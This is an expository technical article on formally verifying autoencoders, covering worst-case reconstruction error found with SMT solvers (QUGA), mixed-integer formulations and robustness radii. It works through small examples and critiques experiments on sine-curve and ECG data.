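# Formal verification of autoencoders: reconstruction error and robustness

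## What is being verified, and why average error is not enough

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or a series of sensor readings. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns x into a shorter list called the latent code. The second half, the decoder, turns the latent code into an output f(x) of the same length as x. Training adjusts the network's weights until the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between x and f(x), is small on average over a set of example inputs. The examples need no labels, because each input is its own target.

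The latent code is usually too short to hold everything in the input, so some reconstruction error remains. Much of the usefulness of autoencoders comes from this loss of information. Encoding tends to remove random noise, so the output is a cleaned copy of a noisy input. The short code can also replace the input in storage or transmission. Because the network usually reconstructs inputs that resemble its training data better than inputs that do not, a large error can indicate an unusual input. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) lists industrial inspection, medical imaging and video surveillance among the fields that use autoencoders for this kind of anomaly detection.

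Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as required on every input in some set. For an autoencoder, the proof might show that the reconstruction error stays below a limit throughout a region containing infinitely many inputs, which testing could never cover completely.

### Distances and regions

Such a statement needs a norm to measure the difference between two lists of numbers. Suppose the input is (0, 0) and the network returns (0.3, −0.4). The L1 norm adds up the absolute differences and gives 0.7. The L2 norm gives the straight-line distance, 0.5. The L-infinity norm (L∞) gives the largest absolute difference in any coordinate, 0.4. From here on, "reconstruction error" means the L∞ distance between x and f(x), unless the text names another norm.

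The choice of error measure matters. If an autoencoder reconstructs a 28 × 28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and gets one pixel wrong by 0.5 and all the others right, its mean squared error over the 784 pixels is about 0.0003, while its L∞ error is 0.5. Training on squared error averages over both the examples and the coordinates of each example, and either average can hide a large local error.

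The region of inputs, A, is often a norm ball: all inputs within distance ε of a reference input x*. In two dimensions the L2 ball is a disc, the L∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε, and the L1 ball is a diamond. With ε = 0.5 and the centre at (0, 0), the point (0.3, −0.4) lies inside the square, on the rim of the disc and outside the diamond. Squares and diamonds have straight edges, so linear inequalities describe them, which suits the solvers that come up below. The letter ε always stands for this input radius. (The 2020 paper that introduced worst-case bounds for autoencoders uses ε for the limit on the error, which is t here.)

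### ReLU networks and their affine pieces

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and passes the result s through an activation function. Most verification work concerns the ReLU, max(0, s), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

In 2020, Böing, Roy and colleagues, in *Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, illustrated their method with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, a latent code of one number h, and two outputs:

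h = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  f(x) = (2h, −2h).

When x₁ ≤ x₂, the ReLU is inactive and the output is (0, 0). When x₁ > x₂, the ReLU is active and the output is (2x₁ − 2x₂, 2x₂ − 2x₁). The network is therefore an affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) on each side of the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and the two sides are its affine pieces.

Larger networks work the same way. An input's activation pattern is the set of ReLUs that are active for it, and all inputs with the same pattern pass through the same affine function. These inputs form a convex region with flat sides, because each ReLU contributes one linear inequality. A network with k ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ patterns, which is the main reason large networks are hard to verify. *Verification of Unsupervised Neural Networks* (Böing, 2023) plots a network that stretches, rotates and shifts inputs quite differently in neighbouring regions.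 A good result at one test input is therefore weak evidence about the regions next to it. If a region contains no test input, the test results constrain the network there only because the affine functions of neighbouring regions must agree on their shared boundary.

### Average error, sampled error, largest error

Over the square where x₁ and x₂ both run from −1 to 1, the average reconstruction error of the two-input network is 1. The largest error is 3, at the corner (1, −1), where the network returns (4, −4). The error exceeds 2.5 on 1/48 of the square, and a tester who draws 48 random points has about a 36 percent chance of missing that region.

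Random sampling is much less likely to land near the worst input as the number of input dimensions grows. On a single affine piece, the reconstruction error is a convex function, so it peaks at a corner of the piece, and Böing found that the worst inputs usually sat at corners of the whole region. A box in 35 dimensions has about 34 billion corners. If only one of them has a large error, the chance that a random point falls within a tenth of the box's width from that corner in every dimension is 1 in 10³⁵.

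In their 2020 experiments, Böing and colleagues trained autoencoders with 35 inputs and five hidden ReLUs on windows from noisy sine curves and recorded heartbeats. They then estimated the largest error in each of twelve regions, both by sampling and with a solver that can bound the error over a whole region. For one sine region, sampling found a largest error of 0.211, while the solver put the true value within 0.025 of 0.297. For another, the figures were 0.255 and 0.422. The sampling estimate was lower in all twelve regions, at 60 to 88 percent of the solver's value, and on the sine data more computing time did not close the gap.

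The largest error found by sampling is a lower bound on the true maximum, because a tested input produced it. Sampling gives no upper bound, however many inputs are tested. A directed search usually finds worse inputs than random sampling does, but it gives no upper bound either, because it can miss a worse input.

Work on classifiers had already shown that a network can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail on inputs chosen to fool it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51 percent right. Much smaller changes, computed to cause errors, reduced its accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an example rarely hits.

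Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, make the same point about a system that sends images by radio as latent codes. Training optimises the system's average performance over the channel conditions it meets, and finite testing can reveal some failures but cannot rule out others. In tests on real radio hardware, the worst error they observed was 0.082, against a proven bound of 0.128. If the channel stays within the limits that the proof assumes, the true worst case lies between those two numbers.

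An autoencoder can also fail by having low error on inputs it should reconstruct badly. Bouman and Heskes consider training data that lie on the diagonal, where both coordinates are equal. A ReLU autoencoder with a one-dimensional code can reconstruct all of these points perfectly, and it will then also perfectly reconstruct (c, c) for a c far larger than anything in the data. An anomaly detector built on this network has zero error on normal test data but misses anomalies at any distance along that line. Here the property worth proving would be that the error on such anomalies is large.

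### The verification question

All these cases fit one form. Given a network f, a region A and a property P of the input and output, verification asks whether

for every x in A, P(x, f(x)) holds.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) expresses the property as a function of input and output that must stay at or above zero throughout a box of inputs. In practice, a solver often works on the negation, that P fails for some x in A. Finding such a counterexample refutes the claim, and showing that none exists proves it.

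For the two-input network, the property can be proved by hand. Let A be the square from before, which is the L∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), and let P be the property that the reconstruction error is at most 3. Where the ReLU is inactive, the output is (0, 0) and the error is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it is at most 1. Where the ReLU is active, the errors in the two coordinates are |2x₂ − x₁| and |2x₁ − x₂|. Over an L∞ ball of radius ε around the origin, a weighted sum of the inputs is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so both errors are at most 1 × (2 + 1) = 3. These two cases cover every input in A, so P holds. With a limit of 2.9, the property would be false, because the error at (1, −1) is 3.

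A verifier is sound if it never proves a false statement. It is complete if it always settles the question, given enough time. Papers define these terms slightly differently. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) allows a solver three answers (holds, violated, unknown) and calls the solver sound if "holds" is always right. Completeness then requires that it never returns "unknown" and that "violated" is always right too. The 2024 paper on branch and bound instead includes in soundness the requirement that counterexamples be genuine. Software that implements a sound algorithm can still be unsound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that heuristics inside sophisticated solvers may break soundness.

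Complete methods work through the affine pieces, ruling out as many as they can without a separate check. Incomplete methods save time with a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains everything the network can do. If P holds for the larger set, it holds for the network, but a failure there is inconclusive because the point that violates P may lie in the part that the relaxation added.

The loosest common relaxation keeps only an interval for each neuron. In the two-input network, x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h lies between 0 and 2 and the first output between 0 and 4. Since x₁ can be as low as −1, the interval method bounds the first coordinate's error by 5. This bound is valid but far too high, because the intervals don't record that a large h requires a large x₁. The method would return "unknown" for the property that the error stays below 4, even though the property holds.

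A tighter relaxation encloses the ReLU between straight lines. Over the interval from −2 to 2, max(0, s) never rises above the line s/2 + 1. Replacing h by that line gives 2h − x₁ ≤ 2 − x₂ ≤ 3, and the same argument works for the second coordinate. The bound is now exact. On deeper networks, the slack from each layer carries into the next, and bounds are seldom this good. Le and colleagues describe a widely used method, α-CROWN, that uses extra computation to adjust the slopes of the lower lines and tighten the result. Complete verifiers often run such relaxations internally to discard cases quickly.

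### Why the definition for classifiers does not carry over

For a classifier, the usual property P is that the label stays the same throughout a small ball around a correctly classified input. An autoencoder outputs a list of real numbers instead of a label, and these normally shift a little whenever the input does, which may be what the user wants. The right output for a disturbed input also depends on the task, since a compressor should return the disturbed input and a denoiser should return the clean original.

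Researchers verify two properties instead of an unchanged label. The first bounds the reconstruction error, so that f(x) stays within t of x for every x in A. The second bounds the change in output, so that every input within ε of x* has an output within some δ of f(x*). The second property does not guarantee the first, because a network that returned the same output for every input would satisfy the second but could still have a large reconstruction error.

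### How the field got here

A 2014 conference paper by Szegedy and colleagues set off a long contest between attacks on classifiers and defences against them. One response was to prove that no attack exists within a given region. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an SMT solver for ReLU networks, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution and finds one if it does. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex proved properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs, including that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

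Soon after, Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, proposed a way to verify variational autoencoders, which are generative models whose latent codes are partly random. An extreme random draw can always produce a bad output, so a worst-case requirement makes little sense for these models. They instead required properties to hold with high probability for every input. Their experiments, however, were on neural processes, a different kind of model that predicts functions.

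The first proven bounds on an autoencoder's reconstruction error date from 2020. Böing and colleagues used Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, to bound the error of the small time-series networks described above. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) used a relaxation to bound the error of a much larger variational autoencoder for handwritten digits. A work-in-progress paper, *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool* (2022), calls its approach the first formal verification of autoencoders, but the two 2020 papers had already verified them.

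As of 2026, the best general verification tools can handle networks with millions of parameters, according to Le and colleagues. Autoencoders still need special treatment. To bound the error of their image decoder, Le and colleagues had to extend an existing verifier to an activation function it did not support and retrain the decoder with one type of layer replaced.

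## Worst-case reconstruction error found with an SMT solver

QUGA ("quality guarantees for autoencoders"), a 2020 method by Böing and colleagues, finds the largest reconstruction error of a trained autoencoder over a region of inputs, to whatever accuracy the user sets. It uses an SMT solver to check whether any input in the region has an error above some value t, and repeats this with different values of t until the largest error is known to lie in a short interval.

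### Large-error inputs and the worst-case error

An autoencoder should return its input, so Böing and colleagues call an input x adversarial at threshold t if

dist(x, f(x)) > t,

where dist is some distance between two lists of numbers. "Large-error input" is a plainer name, because the definition doesn't require x to be a disguised version of a genuine example, or even to lie near the training data.

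The worst-case error of f in a region A is

wce(f, A) = sup { dist(x, f(x)) : x in A },

the smallest number that the error never exceeds in A. The definition needs a region because the error usually has no limit over all possible inputs. The two-input network from the previous section returns (0, 0) for any input (−c, 0) with c positive, so the error is c, however large c is. QUGA leaves the choice of A to the user, who has to know which inputs matter in the application.

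Böing and colleagues regard the general problem as intractable and solve a version with four restrictions:

- Every neuron is linear or a ReLU.
- The distance is L1 or L∞.
- The region is a finite union of polytopes, which are bounded shapes that finitely many linear inequalities cut out.
- The result is correct to within a chosen search accuracy a, because a single query can only compare the error with a fixed t.

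The restrictions on neurons, distance and region keep the problem within linear real arithmetic, a logical language that combines linear equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Good solvers for this language existed long before anyone applied them to neural networks. The L2 distance would introduce squares of variables. Complete procedures can handle products of variables, but their worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially, and Böing and colleagues rule them out as too slow.

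A bound on the L∞ error also limits the squared error that training minimises. If no coordinate is off by more than t, the mean squared error of any reconstruction is at most t².

### Building the formula

The formula contains one variable for the value of each neuron, inputs and outputs included. It has three parts, joined by "and".

The network part describes what each neuron computes. A linear neuron with incoming values x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and constant b contributes a single equation for its output y:

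y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

A ReLU neuron needs a second variable, s, for the weighted sum, and a choice between two cases:

s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and either (s < 0 and y = 0) or (s ≥ 0 and y = s).

The region part lists the inequalities of a polytope. If A consists of several polytopes, "or" joins their lists. A box in 35 dimensions takes 70 inequalities, two for each coordinate.

The error part requires the distance between input and output to exceed t. Under the L∞ distance, this happens when at least one coordinate is off by more than t, so the formula uses "or" to join the inequalities xᵢ − yᵢ > t and yᵢ − xᵢ > t for all coordinates. For the L1 distance, the formula adds up absolute values, each of which is a choice between two cases, much like a ReLU.

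For the two-input network and the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1, the complete formula is short:

| Part | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Network | s = x₁ − x₂; either (s < 0 and h = 0) or (s ≥ 0 and h = s); y₁ = 2h; y₂ = −2h |
| Region | −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1; −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 |
| Error above t | x₁ − y₁ > t, or y₁ − x₁ > t, or x₂ − y₂ > t, or y₂ − x₂ > t |

The formula printed in the 2020 paper mistakenly defines the second output as −2 times itself instead of −2 times h, and Böing repeats the mistake in his thesis. Only zero equals −2 times itself, so the printed formula describes a network that returns (2h, 0). The worst-case error happens to be the same, because the first coordinate alone reaches an error of 3 at (1, −1), but using the printed formula for another region could give a wrong answer.

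The formula grows in proportion to the number of neurons and the number of inequalities that define the region. For the largest networks in the 2020 experiments, which had 35 inputs, five hidden ReLUs and 35 linear outputs, it contains about 200 equations and inequalities. Generating the formula takes almost no time. Most of the work is in solving it, because each ReLU can be active or inactive, so every additional ReLU doubles the number of possible combinations.

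### How the solver settles a formula

An SMT solver divides the problem between a SAT solver, which handles logic, and a program that handles numbers. It first replaces every linear constraint with a true-or-false variable, which leaves a purely logical formula. The SAT solver then looks for values of these variables that make the formula true. Any such assignment specifies one case for each ReLU and at least one way for the error to exceed t.

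Once the combination is fixed, only a list of linear constraints remains, with no "or". A linear programming solver can quickly decide whether any real numbers satisfy all of them. If some do, the SMT solver reports "satisfiable" and returns the numbers, which include an input x. Otherwise the SAT solver proposes another combination. If every combination fails, the SMT solver reports "unsatisfiable". Practical solvers also record the few constraints that conflicted, so they can skip every other combination that contains them.

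For the two-input network with t = 2.5, the SAT solver might first try the inactive case, s < 0, with x₁ − y₁ > 2.5. Then h and y₁ are both zero, so x₁ would have to be above 2.5. The linear solver rejects this combination because the region allows x₁ to be at most 1. The SAT solver might next try the active case, s ≥ 0, with y₁ − x₁ > 2.5. Now y₁ = 2x₁ − 2x₂, so the condition becomes x₁ − 2x₂ > 2.5. The corner (1, −1) gives 1 + 2 = 3, which satisfies the condition, so the formula is satisfiable.

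With t = 4, the solver must check each of the two ReLU cases with each of the four ways for the error to exceed t. All eight combinations are contradictory, so the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves that the error never exceeds 4 in the square.

The solver can therefore settle a satisfiable formula quickly, because it needs to find only one combination that works, but for an unsatisfiable formula it must rule out every combination. Proving an upper bound on the error always requires showing that a formula is unsatisfiable. A general-purpose solver such as Z3 also spends time on combinations that no input could produce, for example those that activate two ReLUs that can never be active together. This is one reason it handles only small networks.

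Böing and colleagues prove that the formula is satisfiable exactly when A contains an input with an error above t, and that the input values in any solution form such an input. If such an input exists, giving each variable the value that its neuron takes on that input satisfies all the constraints. Conversely, suppose the formula has a solution with input values x. The constraints on the first hidden layer force each neuron's variable to equal the value that the network computes from x. The same is true of each later layer, so the output variables must equal f(x). The region part of the formula then places x in A, and the error part puts its error above t.

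The theorem as printed in 2020 omits the condition that the input must lie in A. Without that condition, the first half is false, because an input outside A with a large error doesn't make the formula satisfiable. *Introducing Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders*, a short 2021 version by Böing, Roy and colleagues, adds the condition.

### From yes-or-no answers to a number

To find the worst-case error wce(f, A), QUGA searches for two values that it lies between: a lower one at which the formula is satisfiable and an upper one at which the formula is unsatisfiable. Both start at a value that the user supplies, such as a rough guess at the error. If the formula is satisfiable there, QUGA doubles the upper value until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. If it is unsatisfiable, QUGA halves the lower value until the formula becomes satisfiable.

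QUGA then bisects the interval. If the formula is satisfiable at the midpoint, the midpoint becomes the new lower value, and otherwise it becomes the new upper value. QUGA stops when the interval is shorter than 2a and returns its midpoint.

For the two-input network, a start value of 1 and an accuracy of a = 0.1 lead to seven queries:

| t | Formula | Worst-case error lies between |
|---|---|---|
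| 1 | satisfiable | 1 and an unknown upper value |
| 2 | satisfiable | (still doubling) |
| 4 | unsatisfiable | 1 and 4 |
| 2.5 | satisfiable | 2.5 and 4 |
| 3.25 | unsatisfiable | 2.5 and 3.25 |
| 2.875 | satisfiable | 2.875 and 3.25 |
| 3.0625 | unsatisfiable | 2.875 and 3.0625 |

The last interval is 0.1875 long, which is less than 0.2, so the search stops and returns 2.96875. The exact answer is 3.

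The returned value is below the true worst-case error, so it is not an upper bound. If only the returned value is available, adding *a* to it gives a guaranteed upper bound, which is 3.06875 here. The search also proves a slightly tighter bound of 3.0625, the upper end of the final interval.

Böing and colleagues prove that the search always ends and that its result differs from wce(f, A) by less than a. The error is continuous and the region is closed and bounded, so the error has a finite maximum and the doubling must stop. From then on, the interval always contains the worst-case error, so once the interval is shorter than 2a, its midpoint is less than a from that error.

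The proof in Böing's thesis excludes the case in which the worst-case error is smaller than a. In that case, repeated halving may bring the lower value below a before any query is satisfiable, and the algorithm then returns that lower value. The result is still accurate to within a. No input has an error greater than twice the returned value, so the worst-case error lies between zero and twice that value. It therefore differs from the returned value by at most the returned value itself, which is less than a.

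The number of queries grows with the logarithm of wce(f, A)/a, so doubling the accuracy takes about one more query. When a query is satisfiable, the published algorithm raises the lower value only to t, although the input that the solver returns may have a much larger error. Raising the lower value to that error instead could save some queries. In the example, the query at t = 1 could have returned (1, −1), which has an error of 3.

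### Experiments on sine curves and heartbeats

The sine series in the 2020 experiments contained waves of two lengths, 35 and 105 steps per cycle, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each reading. A window of 35 readings could hold one full short wave or the beginning, middle or end of a long one. The heartbeats came from the public ECG5000 dataset. Böing and colleagues split each 140-reading heartbeat into four windows.

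For the sine data, each region was a box of width 0.2 in every dimension around the noise-free curve. For the heartbeats, Böing and colleagues averaged the examples in each of the two main classes and allowed a margin of 0.25 around each average. This gave eight boxes, two in each time window, labelled in the table by whether the class lies above or below the other in that window. They used the Z3 solver with an accuracy of a = 0.025.

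| Region | Largest sampled error | QUGA's value | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, full short wave | 0.211 | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Sine, beginning of long wave | 0.255 | 0.422 | 0.447 |
| Sine, middle of long wave | 0.214 | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Sine, end of long wave | 0.189 | 0.266 | 0.291 |
| Heartbeat window 1, lower | 1.189 | 1.359 | 1.384 |
| Heartbeat window 1, upper | 1.255 | 1.453 | 1.478 |
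| Heartbeat window 2, lower | 0.829 | 1.016 | 1.041 |
| Heartbeat window 2, upper | 0.563 | 0.766 | 0.791 |
| Heartbeat window 3, lower | 0.546 | 0.766 | 0.791 |
| Heartbeat window 3, upper | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| Heartbeat window 4, lower | 0.774 | 0.953 | 0.978 |
| Heartbeat window 4, upper | 0.908 | 1.078 | 1.103 |

The last column is QUGA's value plus 0.025. QUGA's value minus 0.025 is a lower bound, and in all twelve regions it is still above the largest error that sampling found, so rounding does not explain QUGA's advantage over sampling.

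Two regions share the value 0.297 and two others share 0.766, but their true worst-case errors may differ. Every value in the column is an odd multiple of 1/64, rounded to three decimals, which is what a search that repeatedly halves an interval would produce.

The errors are large for the size of the boxes. An ideal denoiser would return the centre of the box for every input in it, so its worst-case error would be at most 0.2 on a sine box and 0.25 on a heartbeat box. The trained networks' worst-case errors exceed these bounds in every region, by a factor of three to six on the heartbeats. Böing and colleagues nevertheless judged that the network denoised the heartbeats very well because its outputs looked smooth even at the worst inputs, but a smooth output can still be far from the correct one. On the sine data, the region with the largest error, the beginning of the long wave, also had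 a visibly rougher output at its worst input.

The sine boxes also cover less of the training data than the paper suggests. Böing and colleagues write that each box contains most of the data by construction, which is true of single readings. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, about 95 percent of readings lie within 0.2 of the curve. But a window lies in the box only if all 35 of its readings do. If the noise is independent from reading to reading, about one window in five qualifies. If "width 0.2" means 0.1 to either side, almost none do. The bounds are valid inside the boxes, but they don't apply to the many ordinary noisy windows outside them.

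Böing and colleagues report running times only as a graph for the four sine regions, whose time axis extends to 4,500 seconds, or 75 minutes. That is a long time for a network with five ReLUs, which allow only 32 activation patterns. With 35 outputs, the error can exceed t in 70 ways, so at most 2,240 linear programs settle any query. The same programs could find the worst-case error exactly, without bisection, if each one maximised an error instead of testing it against t. The long running times were probably due to the general-purpose solver rather than the size of the problem. Böing used Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, in all his later verification experiments. KDD-OpenSource's *QUGA*, the code that accompanies the 2020 paper, includes a script for each dataset, so readers can time the original version themselves.

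The thesis also describes follow-up work that tries to lower the worst-case error through training. Instead of the solver, this work used two standard att, methods for classifiers, adapted to follow the gradient of the reconstruction error towards inputs with larger errors, and added the inputs they found to the training data. Böing reports that worst-case errors fell substantially on every dataset and that errors in general also shifted downwards, but he gives no figures. Another variation reverses the error part of the formula to find the smallest error in a region, which is what matters for anomaly detectors.

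### Whether two classes of heartbeat keep separate codes

Böing and colleagues used the heartbeat bounds for a further proof, this time about the latent codes. Many applications pass the latent code to another program, such as a classifier, which cannot distinguish two classes if the encoder gives some members of each the same code. Testing can show that the codes of the training examples differ, but the proof was meant to cover every input in the two boxes.

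Every reading in a class's box lies within 0.25 of the class average. If the worst-case error is at most w, the corresponding output reading lies within 0.25 + w of that average. If the two classes' output ranges don't overlap at some time step, no input from one box can have the same output as an input from the other. Their codes must then differ too, because the decoder maps equal codes to equal outputs.

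The method gives a guarantee if there is a gap between the corridors at even one time step. Böing and colleagues found gaps only in the last of the four windows, and the 2021 version gives time step 137 as an example. In the other three windows, the corridors overlapped at every time step, so the method gave no guarantee.

The last window succeeded because its two average heartbeats were far enough apart, not because its errors were small. By the calculation above, two corridors are disjoint where the class averages differ by more than 0.5 plus the two error bounds, which comes to about 2.58 in the last window. The second and third windows needed differences of only 2.33 and 2.14 and still failed, so their average heartbeats must have been closer together. The method works best on classes that are already easy to tell apart.

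Overlapping corridors don't prove that the codes overlap. Each corridor allows the largest error at every time step and in both directions, but the network may reach that error at only one step, so the real outputs could fill only a small part of the corridor. In general, even identical outputs would not prove that the codes overlap, because a decoder can map two different codes to the same output.

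For this network, the successful proof also implies that a linear classifier on the code could tell every input in one box from every input in the other, which Böing and colleagues do not claim. The decoder is a single linear layer, so the output at step 137 is a weighted sum of the five numbers in the code, plus a constant. At that step, all outputs of one class lie below some value and all outputs of the other lie above it, so the same weighted sum separates the codes.

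Böing and colleagues also write that one could not have checked the latent space directly, because nobody controls where the encoder places each region. An SMT solver can do this check without that control. A formula can contain two copies of the encoder, one with an input from the first box and one with an input from the second, and require the two codes to be equal. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the codes never coincide; otherwise, the solver returns two heartbeats with the same code. Such a query stays within linear real arithmetic, involves only ten ReLUs, and would have given a definite answer for the three windows that the corridors left undecided.

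### Maximising the error directly

SMT solving is one of several complete methods in use. Le and colleagues (2026) also list mixed-integer programming and branch and bound, among others. Mixed-integer programming is an optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can search for the largest error directly, so it doesn't need to test a series of thresholds.

*Certification of Autoencoder-based Models for Dynamical Systems* (Ledda, Deplano and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a related kind of network. The models take the last 100 inputs and outputs of a physical system, compress them into a latent code, and predict the system's next output. The error is the squared L2 distance between the predicted and true next outputs. The system's known equations determine the true output, so the optimisation problem has to describe both the network and the system, and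 its variables include all 100 inputs.

A variable δ that can only be 0 or 1 takes the place of the "or" in the SMT formula. For a ReLU with weighted sum s and output y, the constraints are

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ s,  y ≤ Mδ,  y ≤ s + M(1 − δ),

where M is a large constant. If δ = 1, the constraints force y to equal s, and if δ = 0, they force y to be zero. The system's own changes of regime, such as a change of gear, get similar variables.

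Ledda and colleagues tested networks with 36 ReLUs on three simulated systems. The largest squared errors were 56.40 for a linear system, 58.98 for a vehicle with three gears, and 31.92 for a pair of connected water tanks. The vehicle's speed stayed between 0 and 10, so an error of about 7.7 (the square root of 58.98) makes the worst prediction useless. Part of the reason may be that the training data had few examples near the limits of the search, which allowed inputs from −4 to 4 for the vehicle and the tanks. The training signals had amplitudes drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1.

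These maxima are proven bounds only if M is large enough for every allowed input. Ledda and colleagues suggest setting such constants from the ranges seen in the training data. If an allowed input pushes a neuron beyond that range, the constraints exclude the input, and the reported maximum may be too low. The tank equations also contain square roots, which piecewise-linear constraints can only approximate. QUGA's formula doesn't need M, because the SMT solver handles the two cases of each ReLU directly.

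## Robustness radii, and training an autoencoder to be easier to verify

The worst-case error measures the difference between an input and its own reconstruction. For a denoiser, it is often more useful to compare two reconstructions. Two noisy recordings of the same signal should produce nearly the same output, and a limit on the reconstruction error does not ensure that. *On Training and Verifying Robust Autoencoders* (Böing and Müller, 2022) defines a suitable property and presents a training method that makes it quicker to check. Böing's thesis gives the full account.

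### The robustness radius

An autoencoder f is ε-δ robust at a reference input x* if, for every input x,

dist(x, x*) < ε implies dist(f(x), f(x*)) < δ.

The condition has the same form as the textbook definition of continuity, with the two letters swapped: ε is the input radius here and δ the tolerance on the output. Continuity only requires that some radius exists for every tolerance, however small. Every ReLU network meets that requirement, so the useful question is how large the radius is. For a fixed δ, the robustness radius is

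rob_δ(f, x*) = sup { ε : f is ε-δ robust at x* }.

An SMT solver can check ε-δ robustness for given values of ε and δ under the L∞ distance. The part of the formula that describes the network is the same as for the worst-case error. The other two parts, for a network with outputs yᵢ, are

- x*ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x*ᵢ + ε for every coordinate i;
- yᵢ ≥ f(x*)ᵢ + δ or yᵢ ≤ f(x*)ᵢ − δ for at least one coordinate i.

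Running the network once on x* gives the constants f(x*)ᵢ. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network is robust. Otherwise the solver returns an input in the ball whose output is at least δ away from f(x*).

Böing illustrates the query with a network that has one ReLU:

h = max(0, 2x₁ − 0.5x₂),  f(x) = (h, 0).

(A diagram in the thesis labels the first weight −2, but only the value 2 fits the rest of the example.) The reference input is x* = (0.5, 0), with output (1, 0), and the tolerance is δ = 0.2. With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, so the weighted sum lies between 0.75 and 1.25. The output can therefore move by 0.25, which is more than the tolerance, so robustness fails. The solver might return the input (0.6, −0.1), whose output is (1.25, 0).

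The weighted sum stays positive throughout this square, so the ReLU is always active and the output changes by at most (2 + 0.5)ε. This maximum reaches 0.2 at ε = 0.08, the exact robustness radius.

On larger networks, a bisection on ε finds the radius. It works because a network that is robust at one radius is also robust at every smaller one. In the example, four queries narrow the radius down as follows:

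| ε | Largest change in output | Formula | Radius lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | satisfiable | 0 and 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | unsatisfiable | 0.05 and 0.1 |
| 0.075 | 0.1875 | unsatisfiable | 0.075 and 0.1 |
| 0.0875 | 0.21875 | satisfiable | 0.075 and 0.0875 |

The number of queries again grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the result to the search accuracy. The safe value to report is the lower end of the interval, where the solver has proved robustness, whereas for a worst-case error it is the upper end.

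Sampling and attacks also err in the opposite direction, overestimating the radius, because an input at distance d whose output differs by δ or more proves only that the radius is at most d.

Böing calls this the first verifiable definition of robustness for autoencoders, which is true only in a narrow sense. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* had already derived bounds on nearly the same quantity, the smallest input perturbation that changes a variational autoencoder's reconstruction by more than an allowed amount. Those bounds depend on quantities that training has to control, such as the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder. The SMT query works on any trained ReLU autoencoder without modification and gives the exact radius, up to the accuracy of the search.

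### How the radius relates to the worst-case error

A constant network is ε-δ robust for every ε and δ but useless as an autoencoder. The identity network returns its input unchanged, so it has no reconstruction error on any input, but it also passes on all the noise. Its output moves exactly as far as its input, so its robustness radius is δ.

A proof of denoising needs a radius larger than the tolerance, as these two networks show. If the radius ε is greater than the tolerance δ, disturbances of up to ε in the input shrink to less than δ in the output. No upper bound on the worst-case error can prove this, because the identity network satisfies every such bound without shrinking disturbances.

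A robustness proof does, however, give a bound on the worst-case error. For any x in the ball, the triangle inequality splits the reconstruction error into three steps, from x to x*, from x* to f(x*), and from f(x*) to f(x):

‖x − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖x − x*‖ + ‖x* − f(x*)‖ + ‖f(x*) − f(x)‖.

If f is ε-δ robust at x*, the first term is at most ε and the last at most δ. The worst-case error on the ball is therefore at most

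ε + δ + ‖x* − f(x*)‖,

and the final term requires only one run of the network. In the one-ReLU example, the error at x* is 0.5, so the bound on the ball of radius 0.08 is 0.08 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.78. The true worst-case error there is 0.62, at the corner (0.58, −0.08). The bound is loose because it assumes that all three differences can be at their largest in the same coordinate and the same direction.

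The same inequality also implies that the error anywhere in the ball is at least ‖x* − f(x*)‖ − ε − δ. This is useful for anomaly detection, where Böing suggests proving that all points around a known anomaly also count as anomalous. If the network reconstructs the anomaly badly enough and is robust around it, every point in the ball has a large error.

Conversely, if the worst-case error on the ball is at most w, the output moves by at most 2w + ε. This guarantee is weak because the bound is never smaller than ε, the farthest the input can move.

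### Proving that an autoencoder denoises

Böing tested the definition on an autoencoder for noisy sine curves of 30 readings each. He had trained it with the standard denoising method, which adds Gaussian noise to each training input but keeps the original as the target. With the noise-free curve as the reference input and a tolerance of 0.1, the radius was 0.288. This means that if no reading is off by more than 0.288, the output stays within 0.1 of the output for the noise-free curve.

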